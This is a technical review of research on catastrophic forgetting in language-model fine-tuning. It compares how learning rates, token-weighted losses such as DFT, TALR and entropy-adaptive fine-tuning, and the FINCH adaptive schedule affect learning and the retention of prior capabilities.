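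Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found just that. They took four models with about a billion weights each (two versions of OLMo, plus Hubble and Gemma 3) and trained them on the preferred replies from a dataset of conversations with an assistant. After a short warm-up, they held the learning rate constant and trained until the model stopped improving on held-out conversations or reached 30,000 updates. During training they recorded the training loss and the average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC, PIQA and HellaSwag.

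All the models lost some accuracy on the benchmarks, but among runs that reached the same training loss, those with higher learning rates lost more. So the low-rate runs did not keep more accuracy merely by fitting the training examples less well. On a second dataset, Tülu 3, most of the forgetting happened at the start of training, and accuracy changed little after that.

Matching runs by training loss has a drawback when choosing settings, because two models with the same training loss can still perform differently on new questions from the target task. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge this and say they can't recommend how to balance forgetting against target performance on unseen data. Their result is therefore more direct evidence for an explanation of the damage than for any particular learning rate.

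### How far the internal representations move

Rofin and colleagues compared the model's activations before and after training to see what the learning rate changes inside it. Each layer of a language model reads a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it. Across many tokens, these lists vary much more in some directions than in others, and the directions with the most variation roughly show how the model represents text at that layer.

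The researchers found the top $k$ directions for the starting model and for the fine-tuned model and averaged the angles between the two sets:

$$\mathrm{MPA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \arccos\left(\sigma_i\left(Q_{\text{base}}\,Q_{\text{FT}}^{\top}\right)\right)$$

Each $Q$ holds one model's main directions as rows, and $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the product. It is 1 where the two sets share a direction and 0 where their directions are perpendicular. When $k=1$, the formula gives the ordinary angle between two lines. The mean principal angle (MPA) is zero if training leaves the main directions unchanged and grows as they rotate.

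At equal training loss, the activations of models trained with higher learning rates had rotated further. For Gemma 3, the researchers repeated the comparison with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into more interpretable features, and the two measures agreed almost perfectly. The rotation doesn't prove that knowledge has disappeared, because later layers may change to match and still process the rotated activations correctly. The evidence that the rotation matters is that it coincided with the lower benchmark scores.

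### Why large steps cause more drift for the same learning

Rofin and colleagues explain the extra rotation by comparing how much a step reduces the loss with how much rotation it adds. For each of OLMo's first 100 updates, they measured the loss and the angle at intermediate points between the old and new weights. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The loss curve was convex on average, falling quickly at first and then more slowly. Lengthening a step therefore adds rotation at a roughly constant rate but reduces the loss by less and less.

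As a small numerical example, suppose that a step of size $a$ causes drift $a$ and lowers the loss by $a - a^2/2$, and that we want to lower the loss by 0.5 in total. We allow fractional numbers of steps to keep the comparison simple.

| Step size | Loss reduction per step | Steps needed | Total drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 5.26 | 0.53 |
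| 0.01 | 0.00995 | 50.3 | 0.503 |

One large step causes a drift of 1, while steps of 0.1 achieve the same reduction with a drift of about 0.53. In general the drift is $0.5/(1-a/2)$, which approaches 0.5 as the steps shrink but never goes below it, so learning requires some drift and only the excess comes from the step size. Lowering the rate indefinitely isn't worthwhile, because going from 0.1 to 0.01 (last row) takes almost ten times as many steps and reduces the drift by about 0.02.

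The saving assumes that every step begins on a fresh slope and reduces the loss by as much as the one before. If all the steps instead ran down a single parabola in one direction, ten steps of 0.1 would end exactly where one step of 1 ends, with the same loss and the same drift. Real training falls between these two cases. Each update uses different examples and points in a somewhat different direction, so small steps can change course where a large step overshoots. The drift from successive updates may also partly cancel, but the table doesn't account for this because it simply adds the drift from each step.

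Rofin and colleagues find that the runs differ as this account predicts. Early in training, the angles separated by learning rate while the losses stayed close together. The early updates therefore did much of the extra damage from a high learning rate.

### A network small enough to inspect

In a large language model one can't point to the weight that stores a particular ability. Rofin and colleagues therefore also studied a diagonal linear network, in which one can see directly what training preserves. It predicts a number from 100 inputs by giving each input a weight and adding up the results. Each weight is the product of two trainable numbers, $w_i = u_iv_i$, and training minimises the squared error

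$$\frac{1}{2}\left\lVert X(u \odot v) - Y \right\rVert^2$$

where $X$ holds the inputs, $Y$ the correct outputs, and $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. Some inputs mattered in pretraining only, some matter in fine-tuning only, and some matter in both. The network starts with the pretraining weights. There are fewer training examples than inputs, so many different sets of weights fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, including some that keep much of what pretraining put there.

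Rofin and colleagues trained the network with small steps and with large steps, each time until the error was almost zero. It stayed closer to its starting weights with small steps, while large steps removed much of the weight on inputs that had mattered only in pretraining, although the fine-tuning objective didn't require this. Both solutions fit the training data, so the step size determined which one the network reached. The researchers link the result to earlier theory in which large steps weaken the influence of the starting weights on where training ends.

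In this small model, forgetting moves the network closer to the correct weights for the fine-tuning task, because those weights are zero on the pretraining-only inputs. This may help explain why a higher learning rate sometimes improves the target-task score while damaging other capabilities. The analogy is limited, since a language model has many layers and its inputs can't be divided neatly into old and new.

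### Sharpness left over from pretraining

Whether a step is too large also depends on how strongly the loss curves around the starting model. Sharpness measures this, usually as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which gives the curvature in the most curved direction. For plain gradient descent on a slope $g$ with curvature $h$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ moves a distance $\eta g$ and lowers the loss by

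$$\eta g^2\left(1 - \frac{\eta h}{2}\right)$$

Setting $g$ and $h$ to 1 gives the numerical case above. If the curvature doubles, a step of 0.5 causes as much drift per unit of learning as a step of 1 did before. When $\eta$ reaches $2/h$, the step leaves the loss unchanged, and larger steps raise it. The damage from a given learning rate therefore depends on the curvature, so a rate that does little harm to one starting model can severely damage another.

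A model's sharpness at the start of fine-tuning depends partly on how its developers ended pretraining. At a high learning rate, training can't settle in a region that curves too strongly, because its steps would overshoot. Developers normally lower the rate towards the end, which allows the model to settle in sharper regions. Rofin and colleagues estimated the sharpness of saved pretraining checkpoints from five models by adding a little random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. (On a model with only 14 million weights, where they could calculate the true sharpness, the estimate followed it closely.)

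Sharpness rose over the course of pretraining. For two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, the learning rate was constant for most of pretraining, and sharpness stayed flat until the rate was lowered, then increased steeply. When the researchers fine-tuned successive SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 updates, forgetting jumped at the same point. This may explain catastrophic overtraining, an effect Springer and colleagues reported in 2025, in which longer pretraining produced a better starting model but a worse fine-tuned one.

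The evidence for the cause rests mostly on timing. The researchers tried to test it by continuing SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 updates, once with a constant learning rate and once with a rate that fell to zero over the second half. Sharpness changed similarly in both runs and, if anything, declined slightly. They suspect that the different training data or the short duration hid the effect, but the experiment does not support their account. The formula for plain gradient descent also applies only loosely to training with AdamW. The SmolLM3 result still gives developers some reason to retest the learning rate when a new version of the starting model comes out.

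### Two theorems about the step size

Lin and colleagues approach the same question through compression. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, so they measure learning and forgetting as changes in expected code length. Their main result is an upper bound. Stated informally, if fine-tuning must shorten the code for the target data by $\Delta$, then the code for data that the model already handled well lengthens by at most

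$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of a single step, between 0 and 1, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps lower only the second term, so even the smallest steps don't guarantee that nothing is lost. The numerical case above has a similar form, with a fixed amount of damage from the learning and extra damage that grows with the step.

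The step $\lambda$ is not the learning rate itself. It describes a change in the model's probabilities, and the theory approximates fine-tuning by a rule that mixes the current probability $q$ of each token with its target probability $p$:

$$q_{\text{new}} \propto q^{\,1-\lambda}\,p^{\,\lambda}$$

If the model gives the right token a probability of 4% and the target is 64%, a step of $\lambda = 0.5$ raises the model's probability to about 21%, while a step of $\lambda = 0.1$ raises it to about 6%. Lin and colleagues assume that a lower learning rate means a smaller $\lambda$.

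They also assume that each update changes the model's predictions only slightly, and that the model already predicts most tokens in the target data well, with only a small share needing a large correction. Finally, they assume that the weights can make that correction without changing the other predictions very much. This last assumption is the most delicate, because much of the worry about forgetting is about uncontrolled side effects on other predictions.

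Their other theorem gives the largest step that keeps forgetting within a chosen limit. If the code for earlier data may lengthen by at most $\varepsilon$, that step is proportional to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the average number of low-probability tokens in a training example. Quadrupling $s$ therefore halves the largest safe step. This matches the ESCI results, in which training on labels alone tolerated a higher learning rate than training on labels with written reasoning.

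An upper bound limits how much a model can forget, but the model may forget less than the bound allows. Suppose the bound allows the code to lengthen by 0.5 at a high learning rate and by 0.3 at a low one. The actual increases could be 0.1 and 0.2, so the low rate would do worse even though both increases are within their bounds. The theorems show that smaller steps give a better guarantee under these assumptions. Only experiments can show whether smaller steps lead to less forgetting, and Lin and colleagues leave open how to choose the best rate in practice.

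### When the lower rate retained less

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a low rate did worse in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written solutions that included the trial and error leading to the answer. One epoch took 80 updates at a batch size of 256. The table compares one epoch at $5\times10^{-5}$ with two epochs at $10^{-5}$. The last column gives the average over three seeds after 40 updates of a planned eight-epoch run at $5\times10^{-5}$. All figures are percentages.

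| Benchmark | Starting model | $5\times10^{-5}$, 1 epoch | $10^{-5}$, 2 epochs | $5\times10^{-5}$, 40 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.8 | 90.5 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 14.7 | 44.3 | 39.0 | 39.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 42.2 | 38.2 | 38.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 41.8 | 44.6 | 40.1 | 40.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 61.8 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |
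| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2 | 54.3 | 41.6 | 45.4 |
| TruthfulQA (helpfulness of answers) | 94.4 | 79.3 | 63.6 | 77.9 |

The two rates are only 1.6 points apart on MATH500, but on IFEval the model loses 9.9 points at the higher rate and 22.6 at the lower one. The helpfulness of its TruthfulQA answers also falls twice as far at the lower rate. Choosing by target score alone would have picked the higher rate here, and so kept more of the model's earlier behaviour than lowering the rate as a precaution.

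The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the low-rate model was trained on every example twice and had twice as many updates. It was still 5.3 points behind on AIME24. After one epoch, it had reached only 82.2% on MATH500 and its IFEval score had already fallen to 40.5%, so the extra epoch did not cause the poor IFEval result.

The more likely cause is that training stopped too early. In the eight-epoch run at $5\times10^{-5}$, Ren and colleagues found that many abilities declined and then recovered. IFEval dropped from 64.2% to 35.6% within 20 updates, recovered to 58.2% after 80, and ended at 68.4%. MATH500 recovered much sooner, reaching 88.1% by update 40, when IFEval was still at 45.4%.

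After two epochs, the low-rate model seems to have reached about the same point as the high-rate model after 40 updates, during the dip. Their scores on the five reasoning benchmarks, shown in the last two columns of the table, differ by less than one point, though the match is poorer for the helpfulness of TruthfulQA answers. The low-rate comparison ends after two epochs, so it doesn't show whether longer training would have brought the same recovery.

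The length of the responses supports this reading. The starting model used about 3,700 tokens per IFEval answer. After 20 updates at the higher rate, the average was 28,300, close to the limit of 32,768, so many answers probably never finished. By the last update, the average was back to 3,800. Early in training, the model had learned to think at length but not to finish. A benchmark score from that stage reflects the unfinished training more than any permanent loss of capability.

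### The starting model and the length of training

Ren and colleagues began with a base model, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant, so it still had a lot to learn about following instructions and ending answers properly. The training solutions came from Qwen3-32B, which had already learned these skills, so they could teach some of them alongside the mathematics. More training at a high enough learning rate then improves the IFEval score, and a model whose training is cut short misses that improvement.

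An instruction-tuned model, by contrast, has already learned to follow instructions, and training on patient notes or product labels adds little to that ability. The best realistic outcome on IFEval is therefore usually to lose nothing, which favours small changes to the model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, and Joshi and colleagues worked mainly with instruction-tuned models too.

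The type of starting model can't be the only explanation, because Rofin and colleagues also began with base models and found that lower rates preserved more. But they tested science knowledge and common sense, which models acquire in pretraining and which training on assistant conversations does little to improve. Whether a higher rate helps or hurts an ability seems to depend on whether the target data teach that ability or only disturb it. A direct test would be to train the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model on the same data at several rates, until each run finishes learning.

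Training length matters in any comparison of learning rates. If all runs get the same small number of updates, the low-rate runs may stop before they have learned the task. Their target scores then make a low rate look inadequate when it only needed more updates. Stopping early can also make a low rate look better at preserving earlier capabilities than it is, because the model has barely changed. If the target score is still climbing after one or two epochs, the run was too short to judge that rate.

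High learning rates can still harm base models. Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 16 epochs under increasingly aggressive schedules. With a rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ that gradually fell, performance held steady or kept improving. When the rate was held constant at $5\times10^{-5}$, some abilities outside mathematics began to decline late in training. At a constant $10^{-4}$, the decline was broad and included mathematics. Responses, which had become shorter as the model recovered from the early dip, also grew longer again. Very long answers can therefore indicate either too little or too much training, and a developer needs several checkpoints from the same run to tell which.

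## Loss function: which tokens the model is pushed to learn

The learning rate scales the whole update, while the loss function determines how much each token in the training examples contributes to it. Under plain cross-entropy, much of the update comes from the few tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Several research groups attribute much of the forgetting to these tokens and have proposed losses that give them less weight. But these tokens also contain what is new in an example, so giving them less weight may keep the model from learning the task.

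### The push on an improbable token

A model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A correct token with probability $p$ adds $-\log p$ to the loss, and the derivative of this term with respect to the token's logit is $-(1-p)$. Training therefore pushes that logit up with a strength of $1-p$, which is 0.1 when the token has probability 0.9 and 0.99 when it has probability 0.01. It also pushes the logit of every other token down in proportion to that token's own probability.

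Models usually give low probability to only a few of the tokens they are trained on. Lin and colleagues measured the probabilities that six models gave to the tokens of the MedCalc answers, and the medians were close to 1. The low-probability tokens tended to come early in an answer or at a specialised fact, such as the number in "conversion factor, 3 mme/mg". Others had low probability only because the examples were written in a style unlike the model's own. Even a few low-probability tokens can dominate an update. If an answer has 95 tokens at a probability of 0.99 and five at 0.01, the five supply 84% of the total push.

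A token can be improbable for two reasons, which Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, separate by measuring entropy. For a probability distribution $P$ over the next token, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)$$

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 1%, high entropy means it has no strong prediction, while low entropy means it strongly predicts a different token. Diao and colleagues call the low-entropy case a confident conflict, as when a model would write "ball" where the training text has "truncated icosahedron". To fit the text, training has to weaken a prediction that the model probably uses elsewhere.

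The researchers found many such conflicts in examples written by people or other models, but few in answers the model had generated itself. This is expected, since a model that gives one token a 99% probability will rarely choose another. When they masked the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, forgetting nearly disappeared on their benchmarks, and they concluded that confident conflicts are its main cause. But they also report that this masking made learning on the target task ineffective, and a model that learns less often forgets less too.

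Confident conflicts produce only moderately larger gradients at the logits than uncertain predictions do, so their other argument, that these gradients are very large, explains less than it seems to. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.01. If one other token has 0.98, the gradient over all the logits has a length of about 1.39. If the remaining 0.99 is instead spread evenly over 99 tokens, the length is about 0.99, so the conflict's gradient is only 1.4 times as large, though the effect on the weights may differ by more. The gradient's direction may matter more than its size, because in a conflict most of the downward push falls on one token that the model had learned to expect.

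### Weights for each token

Most of the proposed losses multiply each token's cross-entropy by a weight $w_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta) = -\sum_t w_t \log p_t$$

The training program recalculates the weights as the model changes but treats them as constants when it computes the gradient, so the push on the correct token's logit is $w(1-p)$. The table gives the weights and pushes for a probable and an improbable token.

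| Loss | Weight $w$ | $w$ at $p=0.9$ | $w$ at $p=0.01$ | Push at $p=0.9$ | Push at $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | $p$ | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| TALR with $\tau=2$ | $\max(p^{1/\tau},\,0.01)$ | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.099 |
| TALR with $\tau=0.5$ | $\max(p^{1/\tau},\,0.01)$ | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning | $H_{\text{top-20}}/\ln 20$ | 0.11 to 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.98 |
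| SFT with a KL anchor | $1$, plus a penalty | 1 | 1 | 0.10 before the penalty | 0.99 before the penalty |

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduce Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) in *On the Generalization of SFT*, where they rewrite SFT as a form of reinforcement learning. The model produces its own answers and is rewarded only when it reproduces the example exactly, and the reward is multiplied by $1/p$, where $p$ is the model's probability of producing the example. At a probability of 0.01 this factor is 100. They blame it for unstable training and multiply the loss by $p$ to cancel it. However, the factor does not make the gradient with respect to the logit large. The derivative of $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, and multiplying this by $1/p$ gives $1-p$, which never exceeds 1. DFT's main effect is to reverse the emphasis of SFT, so that a token with probability 0.9 gets about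 nine times the push of a token with probability 0.01.

Lin and colleagues propose Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), which chooses token weights that minimize the total weighted loss plus a term that discourages putting all the weight on a few tokens. Each token's weight is proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token and $\tau$ sets the strength of the added term. They set $\tau$ to the median of the examples' average losses in each batch, so the weights are more even in a difficult batch. A minimum weight of 0.01 keeps the hardest tokens from dropping out.

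With $\tau$ fixed at 1, TALR is the same as DFT except for tokens with a probability below 1%. Lin and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B on MedCalc and got at most 21.7% accuracy, compared with 58.3% when $\tau$ varied. They attribute the drop to the fixed value giving hard tokens too little weight. That explanation can hold only for batches in which $\tau$ would otherwise have been above 1, because a lower $\tau$ gives hard tokens even less weight.

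In entropy-adaptive fine-tuning, the weight depends on the entropy among the 20 most probable tokens, divided by its maximum, so $p$ alone doesn't determine it. The ranges in the table assume that these 20 tokens hold all the probability. A correct token with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 0.02 if one other token has the remaining 99%, and 0.99 if 19 others share it equally. A new name the model can't guess can therefore keep almost its full weight at this probability, while DFT would give it a weight of 0.01.

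A KL anchor leaves the weights at 1 and adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \beta\, D\left(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\theta_0}\right)$$

Here $D$ is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty has no effect at the first update, when the two models are identical, but later it pulls the probabilities back toward their starting values. In one common form, a token that started at probability $p_0$ settles at $(1+\beta p_0)/(1+\beta)$ if the model can fit it freely. If $p_0$ is 0.01, this is 0.505 for $\beta=1$ but 0.999 for $\beta=0.001$. Lin and colleagues used $\beta=0.001$ and found almost no difference from standard SFT at any of three learning rates, but this is weak evidence about the effect of stronger penalties.

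### Standard SFT or TALR

Lin and colleagues' MedCalc results show how the choice of loss depends on the selection rule. The figures are percentages, averaged over the same three models as before.

| Method | Target at $10^{-6}$ | General at $10^{-6}$ | Target at $5\times10^{-6}$ | General at $5\times10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 53.39 | 69.24 | 55.83 | 38.05 |
| TALR | 50.11 | 71.69 | 54.17 | 50.18 |
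| LoRA | 18.13 | 49.04 | 26.55 | 48.27 |

At the lower rate, TALR scores 3.28 points less on the target task and 2.45 points more on general tasks. Target-only selection rejects it. So does a rule that adds the two scores with equal weight, though only narrowly, by 122.63 to 121.80. If $\lambda$ is the value of a point of general performance, measured in points on the target task, TALR is the better choice when

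$$2.45\lambda > 3.28$$

that is, when $\lambda$ is above about 1.34. A developer who considers general performance one and a half times as important should therefore use TALR, and one who considers the two equally important should not.

The average across the three models favors SFT, but the result varies by model. With equal weights, TALR beats SFT by 1.4 points on Qwen2.5-3B and by 1.7 on Gemma3-4B, but trails it by 5.5 on Qwen3-4B, where it loses almost 6 points on MedCalc and gains only 0.4 elsewhere. A developer normally fine-tunes one model, and for two of these three the scores would favor TALR.

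At the higher learning rate, TALR scores 1.7 points lower than standard SFT on the target task, MedCalc, but 12.1 points higher on general tasks. Standard SFT at the lower rate scores only 0.8 points below TALR on MedCalc and 19 points above it on general tasks. Lowering the learning rate therefore helped more than changing the loss. A developer who had tested only the higher rate would have missed this and could have taken the results as strong evidence for the new loss.

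### Why LoRA scored so badly

LoRA scored only 18.13% on the target task at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which is far too low for this method. LoRA changes the model by the product of two added matrices, one of which starts at zero, so small steps have very little effect at first. In the Gemma-3-1B sweep mentioned at the beginning, the best LoRA rates were between 0.0002 and 0.00112, which are hundreds of times higher. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searched from 0.0002 upwards for LoRA and used much lower rates for the other methods. Its LoRA model reached 82.3% on a task where standard SFT reached 83.5%.

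LoRA's general scores on MedCalc need a different explanation. A model that has hardly changed should also have forgotten little, and the two Qwen models did keep most of their general performance. But Gemma3-4B's general score was 12.41% at both learning rates, while its target score rose from 22.3% to 38.6%. Forgetting is unlikely to produce identical scores, so a fault in the evaluation or answer format seems more likely. Without Gemma, LoRA's general average at the lower rate would be 67.4%. The LoRA row is therefore poor evidence about both learning and forgetting.

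### How researchers judge a new loss

Research on image classifiers had already shown the danger of judging a loss by one score. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2021), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with a range of losses. Many of these losses gave higher ImageNet accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy but produced features that, when kept fixed, were substantially less useful for other image tasks. The choice of loss mattered little when the whole network was fine-tuned on the new task. The study measured transfer to later tasks, not whether networks lose earlier abilities, but in both cases it is a mistake to assume that the best-scoring loss is best for everything.

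The main evidence for DFT is target scores. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with standard SFT and to 37.2% with DFT, and the other four models also did better with DFT. They trained each model at only one learning rate, $5\times10^{-5}$ for all but one. At that rate, standard SFT lowered some mathematics scores below those of the starting model, so a lower rate might have narrowed the gap between SFT and DFT.

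The testing method may also have helped DFT. The models sampled each token according to its probability, so a model that concentrates more probability on its most likely tokens makes fewer random mistakes. DFT gives the most weight to tokens that already have fairly high probability, so it could improve the scores without teaching the model much new mathematics.

Diao and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on 19,000 mathematics problems with answers from a much larger Qwen model, then measured both mathematics and general performance. Each result below is a percentage averaged over three runs. The general score combines MMLU, IFEval and CLUEWSC, a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to.

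| Method | Qwen3-4B: maths | Qwen3-4B: general | Qwen2.5-32B: maths | Qwen2.5-32B: general | GLM4-9B: maths | GLM4-9B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.3 | 81.1 | 43.8 | 84.8 | 34.5 | 76.6 |
| Standard SFT | 69.4 | 76.5 | 66.5 | 81.6 | 40.1 | 70.6 |
| SFT with a KL anchor | 69.0 | 79.6 | 53.6 | 80.9 | 36.7 | 70.5 |
| Sanyal and colleagues' weights | 69.2 | 79.1 | 65.4 | 82.4 | 40.4 | 71.4 |
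| DFT | 63.5 | 78.1 | 55.3 | 80.7 | 36.4 | 68.2 |
| TALR | 64.4 | 76.2 | 59.5 | 79.9 | 40.0 | 71.5 |
| Entropy-adaptive | 69.3 | 80.1 | 65.5 | 83.7 | 39.4 | 72.7 |

On all three models, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning has the highest general score after training, but selecting by target score alone never chooses it. Its average mathematics score is 0.1 points below the best on Qwen3-4B and 1.0 below on each of the other two models. Two of the three mathematics benchmarks are AIME competitions with 30 questions each, so one more correct answer on either raises the average by 1.1 points. Target-only selection would sacrifice 1.3 to 3.6 points of general performance for a lead that could easily be luck. Weighting the two scores equally would select entropy-adaptive fine-tuning on all three models.

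These results also disagree with those of Wu and colleagues, since DFT did worse than standard SFT at mathematics on every model, and on Qwen3-4B it did worse than no training. The data may explain the difference. Answers from a stronger model contain methods that the smaller one would not choose, and DFT gives little weight to the tokens that express them. DFT also didn't reliably protect general performance, losing more than standard SFT on two of the three models.

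The KL anchor reduced the average drop in general benchmark scores only on Qwen3-4B. Even there, IFEval fell 6.1 points, compared with 1.5 under standard SFT, and a 4.2-point rise on CLUEWSC partly offset that fall in the average. A developer who needs the model to follow instructions would be worse off with the anchor, despite its better average.

### When the hard tokens are the task

Prashant and colleagues object that any loss giving less weight to improbable tokens will be poor at teaching new facts. Suppose a model is trained on a sentence that gives the birthplace of an author who didn't appear in its earlier training data. The town's name is improbable, and yet it is the only part of the sentence worth learning. Its weight increases as its probability rises, but slowly. If training could change only the correct token's logit, raising its probability from 1% to 50% by small steps of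 plain gradient descent would take about 19 times as many steps with DFT as with standard SFT.

To test the objection, the researchers used TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, whose details cannot have appeared in any model's pretraining data. After training, the model answered 400 reworded questions by choosing between the correct answer and several false ones. The researchers measured prior capabilities on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, IFEval and MMLU. The table gives target accuracy in percent and the average change on those four benchmarks in points.

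| Method | Qwen3-4B: target | Qwen3-4B: change | Llama-3-8B: target | Llama-3-8B: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.5 | 0.0 | 52.8 | 0.0 |
| Standard SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| SFT at a low learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| DFT | 55.8 | −1.1 | 58.8 | −4.2 |
| TALR | 62.5 | −2.5 | 63.3 | −4.8 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

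Qwen3-4B learned almost nothing with DFT, and less than a third as much with TALR as with standard SFT. The search covered six learning rates and two batch sizes, so a badly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain these results. Selecting by target-task score alone would correctly reject both losses here, because a model that hasn't learned the facts isn't useful, no matter how much else it retains.

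The objection is weaker when the starting model already knows much of what it needs. On Galician, a language with little text in most pretraining data, Llama-3-8B wrote as well as or better than its starting version in 93.5% of comparisons after DFT and 97.0% after standard SFT. But prior capability fell by 8.6 points with DFT and 8.5 with SFT, so giving hard tokens less weight did not preserve more of it.

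### A learning rate that follows the loss

FINCH, which Prashant and colleagues propose instead, keeps the ordinary loss and changes the learning rate during training. It takes small steps while the loss is high and larger ones as the loss falls. Every token in a batch keeps its full share of the update, even if the model gives it a low probability.

The argument for FINCH begins with the most damage that a single update can do. Let $g$ be the gradient of the batch loss $L$, so that plain gradient descent moves the weights by $-\eta g$. Suppose that the gradient of any earlier text's log-probability has a length of at most $G$, and that its curvature is at most $H_{\max}$. A second-order Taylor expansion then limits the rise in the loss on earlier text:

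$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le \eta\, G\lVert g\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 H_{\max}\lVert g\rVert^2$$

This assumes that the update points in the most harmful direction possible.

The next step connects the gradient to the loss. For one token, the gradient at the logits is the difference between the model's probabilities $P$ and the target probabilities $Q$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that difference:

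$$\lVert P-Q\rVert_2 \le \lVert P-Q\rVert_1 \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P)} \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{CE}(Q,P)}$$

where CE is the cross-entropy. If a change in the logits' gradient can grow by a factor of at most $M$ on its way to the weights, averaging over the tokens and examples of the batch gives $\lVert g\rVert \le M\sqrt{2L}$. Substituting this into the first inequality produces the bound:

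$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le \sqrt{2}\,GM\,\eta\sqrt{L} + H_{\max}M^2\eta^2L$$

For a small learning rate the first term dominates. A constant rate therefore allows the most damage at the start, when the loss is highest. Setting $\eta = \kappa/\sqrt{L}$, with $\kappa$ a constant, makes that term the same at every update, and over $T$ updates the total is at most proportional to $T\kappa$. In practice FINCH uses

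$$\eta_i = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{L}_i+\varepsilon}},\; \eta_{\max}\right)$$

where $\bar{L}_i$ is a running average that combines 90% of its previous value with 10% of the current batch loss, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that avoids division by zero. The maximum is $5\times10^{-5}$, and the developer chooses $\eta_{\text{base}}$ by a search. With a base of $10^{-5}$, a loss of 4 gives a rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, and a loss of 0.25 gives $2\times10^{-5}$. The rate reaches its maximum when the loss falls to 0.04.

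The bound motivates this schedule but does not show that it is the best one, as the researchers acknowledge. The bound grows without limit as the loss rises, whereas the gradient at the logits can't be longer than $\sqrt{2}$. More importantly, the derivation is for plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which largely cancels the overall size of the gradient, so a high-loss batch doesn't automatically produce a longer step. This fits another result in the same paper, where lowering the maximum permitted gradient length from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average drop in prior capabilities on Qwen3-4B only from 9.6 points to 8.3.

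FINCH may work mainly because it makes the early updates small. Rofin and colleagues found that early updates caused much of the extra damage at high learning rates. Comparing FINCH with a fixed schedule of the same shape would show whether tying the schedule to the loss adds anything.

### What FINCH is compared with

Prashant and colleagues also tested both models on chemistry questions. Averaged over the three tasks and two models, standard SFT lost 10.3 points of prior capability and FINCH lost 0.65, about 93% less. FINCH did about as well as SFT or better on the target tasks. On chemistry, Qwen3-4B reached 65.0% with FINCH and 62.5% with SFT. After training on the invented authors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 2.6 points with FINCH and 13.9 with SFT. Its stated confidence still became a less reliable guide to whether its answers were correct with FINCH, but the decline was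 smaller than with SFT.

Part of the measured capability loss reflects shorter answers. After standard SFT on the author questions, the average length of Qwen3-4B's IFEval responses fell from 1,721 characters to 572, which makes it harder to satisfy instructions about length and format.

The 93% reduction also depends on how the researchers chose the settings for SFT. They kept the checkpoint with the highest target score on the validation questions, so the figure compares FINCH with SFT selected by target score alone. For their low-rate version of SFT, they used the highest learning rate at which the model lost less than two points on general validation benchmarks. That limit excludes settings where the model forgets slightly more but learns much more, which a rule that weighed both might select.

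The runs at low learning rates may also have been too short. With about 3,600 training examples and a batch size of 16, five epochs on the invented authors take about 1,125 updates, roughly a seventh of what Gemma3-4B needed on MedCalc at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

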